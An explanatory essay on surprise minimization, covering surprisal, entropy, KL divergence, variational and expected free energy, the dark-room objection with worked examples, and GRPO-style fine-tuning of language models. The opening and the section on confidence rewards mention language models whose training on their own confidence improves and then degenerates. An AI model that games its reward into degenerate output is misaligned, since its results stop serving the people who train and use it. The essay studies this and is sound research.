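# Why surprise-minimizing agents collapse into degenerate behavior, and whether language models rewarded for confidence fail for the same reason

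## What does it mean for an agent to minimize its own surprise?

Surprise minimization is the idea that a single aim, keeping what happens close to what one expects, can account for perception, learning and action. It comes from theoretical neuroscience, where Karl Friston's free energy principle describes living things as systems that stay within a narrow range of states (a fish in water, a human body near 37°C) and avoid states that would be improbable for their kind. Engineers have since built artificial agents with the same aim. The best-known objection is that such an agent should settle in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. A similar worry has come up in machine learning since 2025, when researchers began to train language models with rewards that depend only on the models' own confidence. Many of those runs improve for a while and then degenerate. Ordinary words make it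 hard to discuss whether the two cases are related, because "surprise", "uncertainty" and "confidence" each cover several different quantities.

### Surprisal, entropy and the cost of a wrong model

If a model gives an outcome $x$ the probability $p(x)$, and $x$ then happens, its surprise in the technical sense, or surprisal, is $-\ln p(x)$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Surprisal always depends on a model, as *Novelty or Surprise?* points out, even where the notation hides this. The same event can have a low surprisal under one model and a high one under another.

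Take a camera that looks at a street and reports one of four things each minute. Half the time nothing moves. A quarter of the time there is a car, and a cyclist and a pedestrian each turn up an eighth of the time. Under a model with exactly these probabilities the four surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.08 nats. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives an average of 1.21 nats, which is the entropy of the distribution:

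$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. For four outcomes, it is largest when all are equally likely, at $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats.

Now suppose the agent behind the camera does not know these frequencies and gives each outcome a probability of 1/4. Everything it sees has a surprisal of 1.39 nats, so that is also the average. This average, with outcomes drawn from one distribution $p$ and probabilities taken from another distribution $q$, is the cross-entropy of $p$ and $q$. The excess over the entropy, here 0.17 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

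$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the KL divergence as the mean excess surprise of an observer who holds the wrong distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same (Gibbs' inequality). It also changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places, which will matter for language models. Since the excess cannot fall below zero, no model of the street can bring the average surprisal below 1.21 nats. According to *A Measure of Information Available for Inference*, the environment fixes the entropy of the input, and the observer can reduce only the excess. This is true of an observer who only watches, but one who can turn the camera can also change the entropy of the input.

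### Free energy as a ceiling on surprise

Most agents cannot look up the probability of an observation, because observations have causes that the agent does not see. A generative model is a probabilistic account of how hidden states $z$ give rise to observations $x$, usually written as a joint distribution $p(x,z)$. The model is the agent's own, and it may poorly describe the process that produces the observations. To get the surprisal of $x$ from it, the agent would have to sum $p(x,z)$ over every hidden state, which is easy with two states but infeasible with the number that a brain or a robot has to consider.

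Variational free energy avoids the sum. The agent holds a belief $q(z)$ about the hidden state, from some family of distributions simple enough to handle, and gives it the score

$$F(q,x) = \sum_z q(z)\,[\ln q(z) - \ln p(x,z)].$$

Why this has anything to do with surprise becomes visible when one writes $p(x,z)$ as $p(z \mid x)\,p(x)$, the probability of the hidden state given the observation times the probability of the observation. The score then splits in two:

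$$F(q,x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) - \ln p(x).$$

The last term is the surprisal of the observation. The KL term cannot be negative, so the free energy is never less than the surprisal. The two are equal exactly when the agent's belief is the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

In the street example, suppose the hidden state is either "busy" or "quiet", equally likely beforehand, with a car in 40% of busy minutes and 10% of quiet ones. The probability of a car is then 1/4, as before, and its surprisal is 1.39 nats. An agent that sees a car and leaves its belief at fifty-fifty has a free energy of 1.61 nats. Bayes' rule raises the probability of "busy" to 0.8, which lowers the free energy to its minimum of 1.39 nats. The car's surprisal stays at 1.39 nats throughout. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) objects for this reason to the common statement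 that minimizing free energy minimizes surprise, because in general it lowers an upper bound on surprise without changing the surprise itself.

### Three ways to lower it

The active inference framework applies free-energy minimization to action as well as perception. According to *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), its agents can lower free energy by changing their beliefs, changing the parameters of their generative model, or acting on the world. These methods affect surprisal itself in quite different ways.

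Changing beliefs closes the gap between the free energy and the surprisal of the current observation. It affects surprisal only from the next observation on, because the agent uses the new belief to make its next prediction. If the street stays in the same state from one minute to the next, an agent that now puts "busy" at 0.8 gives another car a probability of 0.34. The surprisal of that second car is 1.08 nats, compared with 1.39 for the first.

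Changing the model means moving its probabilities toward the real frequencies. As the agent that began with 1/4 for everything learns how often cars and cyclists appear, its average surprisal falls from 1.39 to 1.21 nats and stays there. Sometimes adjusting the probabilities is not enough. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) observes that if a model is wrong in a meaningful way, the free energy will not fall to a satisfactory level, and the agent then has to choose a different model or alter the structure of its current one.

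An agent's actions change what it observes, and therefore its surprisal. Suppose the agent turns the camera to face a wall, so that nothing moves in 94% of minutes and each of the other three outcomes occurs in 2%. Under the model it learned from the street, the average surprisal drops from 1.21 to 0.76 nats. If the agent then refits its model to the new view, the average drops to 0.29. But if it had kept its original model, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/4, turning the camera would not reduce its surprisal, because every observation would still have a surprisal of 1.39 nats. A monotonous view is unsurprising only under a model that gives monotony a high probability, so much of the argument about the dark room depends on which model the agent has.

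### Language models as policies

A base language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its first stage of training, pretraining, lowers the average surprisal of human writing under the model. Levine notes that this average is a KL divergence plus the entropy of human writing, which the model cannot affect. In the terms used for the camera, pretraining changes the model but involves no acting, because the text is already written.

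Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is different because the model now generates the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt together with the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Training starts from the pretrained model, samples its answers to prompts from a dataset, and gives each answer a reward, usually one number for the whole answer. That number may come from a learned model of human preferences or from a check against a reference solution. In the standard setup, the model's answer does not affect which prompt comes next. But when a language model acts as an agent, for example by browsing or playing a text game, its actions affect what it observes next.

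The rule for changing the policy is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy assigned to the token it sampled, and $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better that token did than the average choice. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Since $-\ln\pi_\theta$ is the token's surprisal under the policy, every such update lowers the surprisal of well-scored outputs under the model that produced them. This holds for any reward, including one unrelated to confidence.

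The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does it without a second network to predict rewards. For each question it samples a group of $G$ outputs (64 in that work), collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and sets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

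with the same value for every token in output $i$. If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are 1.73 for the successful answer and −0.58 for each of the rest. If all four earn the same, every numerator is zero and the question contributes no advantage in either direction. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that this case does not become a division by zero; Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives $10^{-6}$ as the default in the framework used there.

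Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward differences within a group and keeps only their pattern, so rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 produce practically the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Lambert points out that, with right-or-wrong rewards, questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong receive larger advantages. Some researchers therefore leave out the standard deviation. This weakens the signal from hard questions where only a few samples succeed, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

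A policy that chases reward can drift a long way from the competent model it started as. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which changes the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, most often a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). The order of the two distributions matters here. The average runs over the trained policy's own outputs, so the penalty is heavy where the policy puts probability on text that the reference model finds very unlikely, and light where the policy merely stops producing something that the reference model would have produced. By the identity for cross-entropy, the penalty equals the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the reference model, minus the entropy of the policy. GRPO in its original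 form adds the penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and keeps it out of the advantage, so the division by the standard deviation does not touch it. Not everyone keeps it. Lambert reports that many of the codebases for training reasoning models turn the penalty off entirely.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents meant to keep the entropy of the states they visit low. They could not reward low entropy directly, so the agent's reward at each step is the log probability of the new state under a model fitted to the states it has seen so far in the episode. The average surprisal under that model is at least as large as the entropy, as explained above, and equals it only if the model is accurate. An agent with a bad model can be surprised repeatedly by a world that hardly varies. Some writing on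 the free energy principle treats the long-run average of surprise as the entropy itself. *A tale of two densities* explains that this requires an ergodic assumption, roughly that a long enough stretch of one history samples the possible states in their true proportions.

Both of these quantities concern the agent's observations, whereas the confidence rewards for language models concern the model's own output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into two families. Certainty-based rewards use the model's token probabilities and favor answers that it generated with high confidence. Ensemble-based rewards compare several samples and favor answers on which they agree. The two kinds of confidence often occur together, but not always. A model might word a solution in a hundred ways, with high entropy at many tokens, and arrive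 at 12 every time. It might also be nearly certain of almost every token but split evenly at one early choice, so that half the samples end in 12 and half in 15. Neither measure determines how varied an agent's observations are. A policy that always takes the same action has zero entropy, but in a noisy world its observations will still vary widely.

The reward for a language-model agent can also depend on its observations. Wang trained agents to write down what they would see next, and a program compared the prediction with the actual observation and used the score in the reward. This reward concerns surprise at the world, although an accuracy score is not quite a log probability.

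| Quantity | What it depends on | Lowest uncertainty when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of observations | How often each observation really occurs, given how the agent behaves | One observation always recurs | The aim of the agents of Berseth and colleagues |
| Surprise of observations under the agent's model | The observations and the model's probabilities for them | The model gave each observation a probability near 1 | The reward of those same agents; in the form of prediction accuracy, the agents of Wang |
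| Entropy of the policy's own outputs | The policy's probabilities for its next token or action | Nearly all the probability sits on one choice at each step | Certainty-based rewards in the division by He and colleagues |
| Agreement among samples | The final answers of several outputs to one prompt | Every sample ends in the same answer | Majority voting, an ensemble-based reward |

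## Why would such an agent stay in a dark room, and do its expectations get it out?

If an agent's only aim is to avoid surprise, and it is free to move, its best course seems to be to find a place where nothing happens and stay there. People have raised this objection for almost as long as the theory has existed. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes an early technical paper, *Reinforcement learning or active inference?* (2009), on how friends and colleagues "invariably respond" when they first hear the idea. They object that, if it were true, they should close their eyes or head for a dark room.

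Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, soon raised more general puzzles, which Friston (2010) quotes and answers in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*. Thornton asked what decides which causes a brain can represent at all, and whether free energy explains anything that surprise does not. Friston answered that the form of the generative model and its priors decide which causes a brain can represent, and that natural selection may have shaped that form. He answered the second question by saying that an agent can compute free energy but not surprise. The exchange does not mention dark rooms, but Thornton was already asking where the model comes from, and the later debate depends on the answer.

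### Thornton's dilemma

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) presented their disagreement in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton begins with a spectator who arrives for a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch. The spectator can remove the surprise by deciding that this must be an athletics meeting. But the running was surprising only because the spectator had already interpreted the event as a football match. If reducing surprise is supposed to explain how agents come by good interpretations in the first place, the explanation is circular.

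Thornton considers two ways out. The first is to suppose that the agent has no substantive interpretation. It takes in raw sensory data and gives each item a probability equal to the frequency with which it turns up. The model is then accurate by construction, so the KL divergence in the cross-entropy identity is zero, and average surprise is just the entropy of the input. The agent can lower that only by choosing what to be exposed to. It should block its senses, or go to the least stimulating place it can reach and never move again. This is a definite prediction, and for animals it is absurd. (The agents of Berseth and colleagues, whose model is fitted to whatever they have seen so far, are not far from this case.)

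The second way to avoid the dark-room conclusion is to let the agent have any model. The principle then no longer implies any particular behavior, including staying in a dark room. Thornton illustrates this with four robot cameras that minimize surprise while filming a football match. Each sees a blob of pink pixels. The first has a model of light and solid objects, under which pink is fairly unlikely, and it crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second has a model of the image's statistics, under which blobs are quite normal, so it does nothing. The third expects texture everywhere, so it wanders off through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, the least surprising thing it could look at. The fourth understands the world much as people do, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

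A short calculation makes the charge of triviality exact. Take a finite set of observations and any reward $r(o)$ that one might want an agent to pursue. Define a model by

$$m(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{o'} e^{r(o')},$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprisal of an observation under this model is $-r(o) + \ln Z$. Since $\ln Z$ is a constant, the agent with the lowest average surprise is the agent with the highest average reward. Any goal over observations therefore becomes surprise minimization under some fixed model, whether the goal is winning at chess or sitting in the dark. Someone who may choose the model after watching the behavior cannot be wrong.

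Friston accepts much of this. He writes that agents that live in dark rooms "can only exist if they can exist", a deliberate tautology like the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. Such agents do exist, since some animals have evolved to live in caves. Friston claims that the free-energy principle explains how organisms bring this truism about, for instance by showing that they must perform some kind of perceptual inference. This has generally not satisfied critics. *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, though it accepts that a specific hypothesis about how the cortex and thalamus compute is substantive and might be true or false. That distinction seems right, because the principle makes few predictions until someone specifies a model.

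### A room can be dull and surprising at once

Friston replies that the dark room argument confuses two quantities. One is $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensory input, which depends only on the input. The other is $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise of the input given the agent's model $m$. A dark room minimizes $H(s)$, but the agent minimizes $H(s \mid m)$, and an agent that expects a rich and changing world finds darkness improbable. Friston and colleagues compare this to arriving at a football ground and finding it empty, which is surprising even though little is happening. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, say that there is no real problem, only a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

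Suppose an agent has eleven possible observations: darkness and ten different sights in a lit room. Its model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of the ten sights a probability of 0.099. In the lit room, the ten sights do occur equally often.

In the dark room the input never varies, so its entropy is zero. But every observation there has a surprisal of $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.61 nats. In the lit room the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and the average surprisal is $-\ln 0.099$, or 2.31. The agent can halve its surprise by walking out of the most predictable place available. The whole of the 4.61 nats in the dark is KL divergence, while almost all of the 2.31 nats in the lit room is entropy. (The notation $H(s \mid m)$ is a little misleading for this reason, since the quantity is a cross-entropy.)

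The distinction is sound, and it disposes of the simplest version of the objection, on which any surprise minimizer whatever must prefer the dark.

### Getting used to the dark

The calculation kept the model fixed, but an agent is also supposed to reduce its surprise by changing its model. Suppose the agent cannot leave immediately and learns from what it observes. Let its initial probabilities carry the weight of 100 past observations, 1 of darkness and 9.9 of each lit-room sight. After $n$ steps in the dark, it assigns probability $(1+n)/(100+n)$ to darkness and $9.9/(100+n)$ to each lit-room sight.

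| Steps already spent in the dark | Probability of darkness | Surprisal of darkness (nats) | Surprisal of a lit-room sight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 2.31 |
| 9 | 0.092 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.68 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.09 | 4.71 |

After nine steps in the dark room, the lit room becomes the more surprising of the two, so an agent that compares them has a reason to stay. After a thousand steps, it would find the lit room about as surprising as it once found the dark one.

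An agent that is free to leave and looks only one step ahead will leave before it can adapt to the dark. An agent that looks further ahead and can foresee its own adaptation is more likely to stay, because over about 28 steps or more, the total surprisal is lower in the dark. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, relies on a long horizon to get the agent out through curiosity, but a long horizon favors staying when the agent counts only surprise.

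Stronger initial expectations delay the reversal but do not prevent it. The delay grows in proportion to their weight, and if they carry the weight of 100,000 observations, the reversal comes after 8,900 steps. Friston's example is similar, since the visitor at the empty ground stops being surprised after finding a new model, such as having turned up a day early. For the reply to work, at least some of the agent's expectations must resist revision by what it observes, and the distinction between $H(s)$ and $H(s \mid m)$ alone does not establish that they do.

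### Hunger, and other things one can predict

The body seems an obvious source of such expectations, a suggestion *The Problems with Prediction* sets out. Brains receive signals from inside the body as well as from the eyes and ears, and they predict a normal range for blood sugar, hydration and temperature. Staying in the dark room pushes these signals out of that range. The critics thought the room was unsurprising because they considered only light and sound.

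Colin Klein, a philosopher at the Australian National University quoted in Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), points out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that predicts this correctly has no prediction error to reduce. In terms of the two rooms, hunger is one more observation the agent can get used to. It makes a difference only if the agent's expectation of being fed stays fixed as evidence against it accumulates.

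Sun and Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, criticize predictive processing, a family of theories close to Friston's which hold that the mind's basic aim is to minimize the error in its predictions. These theories replace beliefs and desires with predictions. A thirsty person predicts drinking, and drinks to make the prediction true. But the person could always remove the mismatch between prediction and world by no longer predicting the drink, and that may well be easier than finding water.

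Sun and Firestone, following Klein, point out that people do revise the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty." They go without water when they learn that it is unsafe, during a religious fast, or on hunger strike. One could write these exceptions into the prediction and still call it unrevisable, but then one must explain how a mind that cannot revise the prediction came to have a clause about fasting in it. With enough clauses, the prediction becomes an after-the-fact description of how people behave.

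Friston had also suggested that agents make predictions about themselves, including that they do not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone grant that this explains why the agent leaves, but object that the same approach could explain any behavior. People would dance because they predict that they won't keep still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with an argument from the 1950s. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains human behavior, and Noam Chomsky pointed to behavior that nobody rewards, such as children imitating the noise of cars and airplanes. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or true of every possible action, in which case "reinforcement" no longer explained anything.

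The comparison works well against a theory meant to explain all of psychology, but it is weaker against a particular agent whose expectations someone has written down in advance. The agent with the two rooms predicted that it would be in darkness one time in a hundred, and that was enough to work out when it would leave and when it would no longer prefer to.

### Optimism

*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) tries to explain which predictions resist revision and why. It proposes that organisms are biased toward expecting good outcomes. For example, an animal may keep expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, because that expectation is built into low-level bodily mechanisms. The expectation keeps the animal foraging. How firmly an expectation holds depends on its precision, meaning the confidence the system places in it. Precision plays much the same role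 as the weight of past observations did in the two-room example. Some bodily expectations have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers.

This allows for the hunger striker, whose social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than those about the body. It also allows for giving up. Van de Cruys and colleagues give the example of a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics, finds that she isn't, and revises the expectation, so that what had been a goal becomes an ordinary belief. To address when an agent should act and when it should update its expectations, they say that precise predictions about the body's own movements are particularly able to trigger action, and that expectations about which course to take are themselves part of the generative model.

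That last step builds a lot into the model. Van de Cruys and colleagues still insist that the account is testable, because once someone has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimizing prediction error over the long term. This is fair, but the account can't be tested until someone has specified those things.

In their reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. Every bodily expectation comes true there, so optimism about the body gives the agent no reason to leave, yet most people would. Optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes could explain why, but a prediction is optimistic only if it predicts what the person wants. For an ascetic that might be a day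 of solitary meditation, and for someone else a feast. Sun and Firestone argue that the theory, which was meant to do without desires, has reintroduced them all as optimistic predictions.

They add a case in which someone predicts something they don't want. A person on the way to a party predicts drinking too much, and so takes less cash and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions lead people to act in ways that make them true, this one should have led to more drinking, and the friends who heard it should have encouraged that. Someone who expects a stock-market crash also doesn't usually try to cause one. A defender could say that such people don't really predict what they say they predict, but then these people would have to be remarkably ignorant of their own minds. The case is hard for any theory with a single kind of state, because that state has to represent what will probably happen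 and also determine what the agent tries to bring about.

### Keeping preferences apart from beliefs

Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) presents the same difficulty as a dilemma, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024). A prediction must be unrevisable to make an agent act, or the agent will revise it instead. But the same prediction must be revisable for the agent to learn that something is no longer worth having, such as water that turns out to be contaminated. "Humean" refers to the view, named after David Hume, that action needs both beliefs, which should change to fit the world, and desires, which lead the agent to change the world.

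Optimistic expectations cause another problem if they also serve as beliefs. Suppose an animal senses its fullness as 2 on a scale of 10 but expects 10, and it assigns the expectation nine times the precision of the sensation. In the usual case of bell-shaped uncertainties, its belief is the weighted average of the two, 9.2, so it thinks it is nearly full when it is starving. Junker and colleagues cite a description of this condition as a systematic misrepresentation of the environment. On the optimistic account, adaptive action depends on this misrepresentation.

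Newer models in the field no longer use a single kind of state for both beliefs and preferences. In these models the agent ranks courses of action by expected free energy, a score that combines how close the outcomes will be to preferred ones with how much the agent will learn. The standard implementation keeps three sets of numbers. Matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state of the world, matrix B holds the probabilities of moving between states, and matrix C holds the preferred outcomes. Experience updates A and B, but usually not C.

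Junker and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers seeing red but lives in a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue and goes on preferring red. The same kind of agent in the dark room, with the earlier probabilities as its preferences, would learn to expect darkness and stop being surprised by it. But measured against its preferences, darkness scores 4.61 nats at every step and the lit room always scores 2.31, so the reversal in the table never happens.

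Schwartenbeck and colleagues had already built their account in this way. In their equations the distribution over goals is fixed and does not depend on sensory input, and the usefulness of a final state is the logarithm of its probability under that distribution. By the calculation given earlier, this makes the preference distribution equivalent to a reward function. (A frozen reference model with a KL penalty has a comparable fixed role in the training of language models.)

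One version of Friston's reply works, but Sun and Firestone are right about what it concedes. Junker and colleagues describe a choice between parsimony, which means positing only belief-like states, and universality, which means explaining all action. This is a serious concession for a theory that was supposed to explain the mind without desires. An engineer doesn't have that goal and can simply give the agent a fixed preference, but then the preference gets the agent out of the room, and whoever specifies it has to get it right.

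### Is the problem left over from an older picture of the mind?

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the dark room with a simulated active-inference agent. They propose that the puzzle arises mainly because its critics and defenders both assume that an agent should carry an accurate model of the world, a long-standing belief in traditional computational theories of cognition.

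The two-room example supports them in one respect. The dark room became attractive only because the agent kept correcting its model to match what it saw. A model meant to keep the agent alive need not be accurate about the room, and the agent will leave if the model keeps the right kind of error. But a model can be inaccurate in many ways, and some of them would send the agent to look at a tartan flag. Dropping the demand for accuracy removes the paradox but leaves open what should replace it.

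In *Predictive Processing*, a letter he archived but did not publish, Klein (2020) makes a different objection, that the theory's toolkit is too small to describe the brains of creatures that have to act quickly. On the standard account, each level of the brain passes on only the error in the prediction it received. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal is a single bit, right or wrong, the brain has to guess again and again. If the signal carries enough information to correct the guess in one step, it could have described the elephant in the first place, so sending only the error no longer reduces what has to be transmitted. Friston supports the theory by citing Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator must be a model, but Klein notes that Conant and Ashby called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior".

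Klein accepts that modest, local predictive models of the brain succeed, for instance in motor control, but objects to treating a good fit with behavior as evidence of the mechanism. This objection doesn't affect the argument about the two rooms, since a programmed agent can use whatever signals its designer chooses. It does count against Friston's reply as an explanation of why people leave dark rooms, because the fact that an organism would leave if it had certain fixed expectations is no evidence that it has them.

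### What someone still has to write down

Despite these replies, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the objection in *Living on Earth* (2024) and concluded that perception and action cannot be only about reducing surprise. In a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh (2026) answers, much as Friston did, that the criticism fails because human models include a preference for light over darkness. Lundh adds that this shows the need for a much more detailed understanding of generative models. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since Lundh agrees that there are preferences but counts them as part of the model against which surprise is measured.

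Clark anticipated this shift in the burden of explanation in 2012. He agreed that creatures like us are not drawn to the dark room, but said we must then explain how we came to be such creatures. Friston answered that for a given environment only one model has the lowest average free energy, and that selection will find it. Clark objected that a wood contains many animals, each adapted in its own way, and that models can be compared only after fixing a niche and a period for the average. Clark could see nothing in the free-energy account that fixes these. Friston replied that it does, because minimizing free energy at every moment also minimizes the average over time. The two-room example suggests that this reply does not settle the matter, because which room had the lower surprise depended on whether surprise was added up over one step or thirty, and on whether the model could change in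 the meantime.

The designer of an artificial agent chooses what it expects. Junker and colleagues describe a simulation, published by Friston and coworkers in 2009, in which the agent first watched the correct sequence of movements without being able to intervene. It was then allowed to act, and it made its observations match what it had been shown. Its prior expectations got it to the goal because the experimenters had put the solution into them.

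When designers don't know a solution to build into an agent's preferences, they have little guidance on what those preferences should look like. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that the literature had hardly addressed the question. They compared four agents navigating a simple grid, with either hard or soft preferences for the goal, and with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best on the task but learned less about how their world worked.

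## Does valuing information get the agent out of the room?

A fixed preference can make an agent leave the dark room, but someone has to know in advance what the agent should want. Another common reply to the dark-room objection seems to require less advance knowledge. Its defenders hold that an agent that plans ahead will leave the room to find things out, even if it has nothing against the dark, because it cannot keep surprise low for long in a world it does not understand. This reply relies on expected free energy, the score active-inference agents use to rank their plans.

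### The score and its two parts

A plan $u$ is a fixed sequence of actions. Active-inference researchers often call this a policy, a word that elsewhere means a distribution over actions. At a given future moment, the world is in a hidden state $z$ and the agent receives an observation $o$. The agent's model predicts the state under the plan, $q(z\mid u)$, and the observation, $q(o\mid u)$. It also gives the belief about the state that the agent would hold after seeing the observation, $q(z\mid o,u)$. The agent's preferences are a separate distribution, $\tilde p(o)$, which is high for the observations it wants.

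Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give the definition as

$$G(u) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,z\mid u)}\big[\ln q(z\mid u) - \ln \tilde p(o,z)\big].$$

The average runs over what the agent predicts, since it has not observed anything yet. The distribution $\tilde p(o,z)$ is a copy of the model biased toward the agent's goals. It equals $\tilde p(o)\,q(z\mid o,u)$, the preferred observations combined with the states that would explain them. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

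$$G(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z\mid o,u) - \ln q(z\mid u)\big].$$

For each observation, the average of the second bracket over the hidden states is a KL divergence, so

$$G(u) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid u)}\big[-\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{cost in preferences}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid u)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid o,u)\,\|\,q(z\mid u)\big)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}.$$

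The preference term is the average surprisal of the predicted observations, measured against what the agent wants. The expected information gain, also called epistemic value, is how far the agent expects the observation to move its belief about the hidden state. This gain is subtracted, so a plan gets a lower score if the agent expects to learn from it, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest score. Some versions add a similar term for learning the model's parameters. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) calls this term novelty.

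### A lamp worth looking at

Suppose a switch is up or down with equal probability and the agent cannot see it. In the lit room, a lamp shines red if the switch is up and green if it is down. In the dark room, the agent sees darkness either way. The agent mildly prefers the dark, with $\tilde p$ equal to 0.4 for darkness and 0.3 for each color.

Darkness has a surprisal of 0.92 nats against these preferences and provides no information, so the dark room scores 0.92. Either color has a surprisal of 1.20 nats, but seeing it moves the agent from fifty-fifty to certainty about the switch, a gain of $\ln(1/0.5) = \ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Subtracting that gain gives the lit room a score of 0.51, so the agent leaves the dark room.

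The agent leaves the dark room whenever the lit room's preference penalty exceeds the dark room's by less than 0.69 nats. Here the difference is 0.29 nats. With a preference of 0.6 for darkness and 0.2 for each color, the difference would be 1.10 nats and the agent would stay.

After one look, the agent knows how the switch is set. The lamp can now give it no new information, so the lit room's score rises to 1.20 and the agent returns to the dark room. It would have stayed out only if it preferred the light.

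An agent has reason to keep looking if the world keeps changing. If the switch flips with a probability of 5% at each step, a second look straight after the first is worth 0.20 nats, which is too little to make the agent stay, but a look after one step in the dark room is worth 0.31. An agent that plans one step ahead would then alternate between the two rooms. In a stable world, by contrast, the agent gains less from looking as it learns the parameters. If it starts with no idea how often a lamp shines red, its first look is worth 0.19 nats, and the value of later looks falls toward zero.

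### Does the information term come from the mathematics?

Seth and colleagues offered this account in reply to Sun and Firestone. They argue that an agent that has to keep prediction error low over a long period must reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the dark room even if its surprise rises at first. They write that the information term follows from the mathematics and is not an ad hoc addition. This would answer the complaint that defenders of the theory can explain any behavior by adding a suitable prediction, because curiosity would already follow from minimizing surprise.

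The letter cites *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which three of its four authors wrote, and which comes to a less convenient conclusion. The usual argument for expected free energy had been that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to go on minimizing it, and will choose its plans accordingly. Millidge and colleagues point out that this needs a definite notion of the free energy of a future moment, and that more than one is available. They ask for a quantity that keeps two properties of ordinary free energy. It should compare the belief an agent holds after an observation with its generative model, and it should be an upper bound on surprisal. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is

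$$\mathrm{FEF}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,z\mid u)}\big[\ln q(z\mid o,u) - \ln \tilde p(o,z)\big].$$

The free energy of the future differs from the expected free energy $G$ only in using the belief after the observation where $G$ uses the prediction before it. $G$ is therefore exactly the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is there "by construction".

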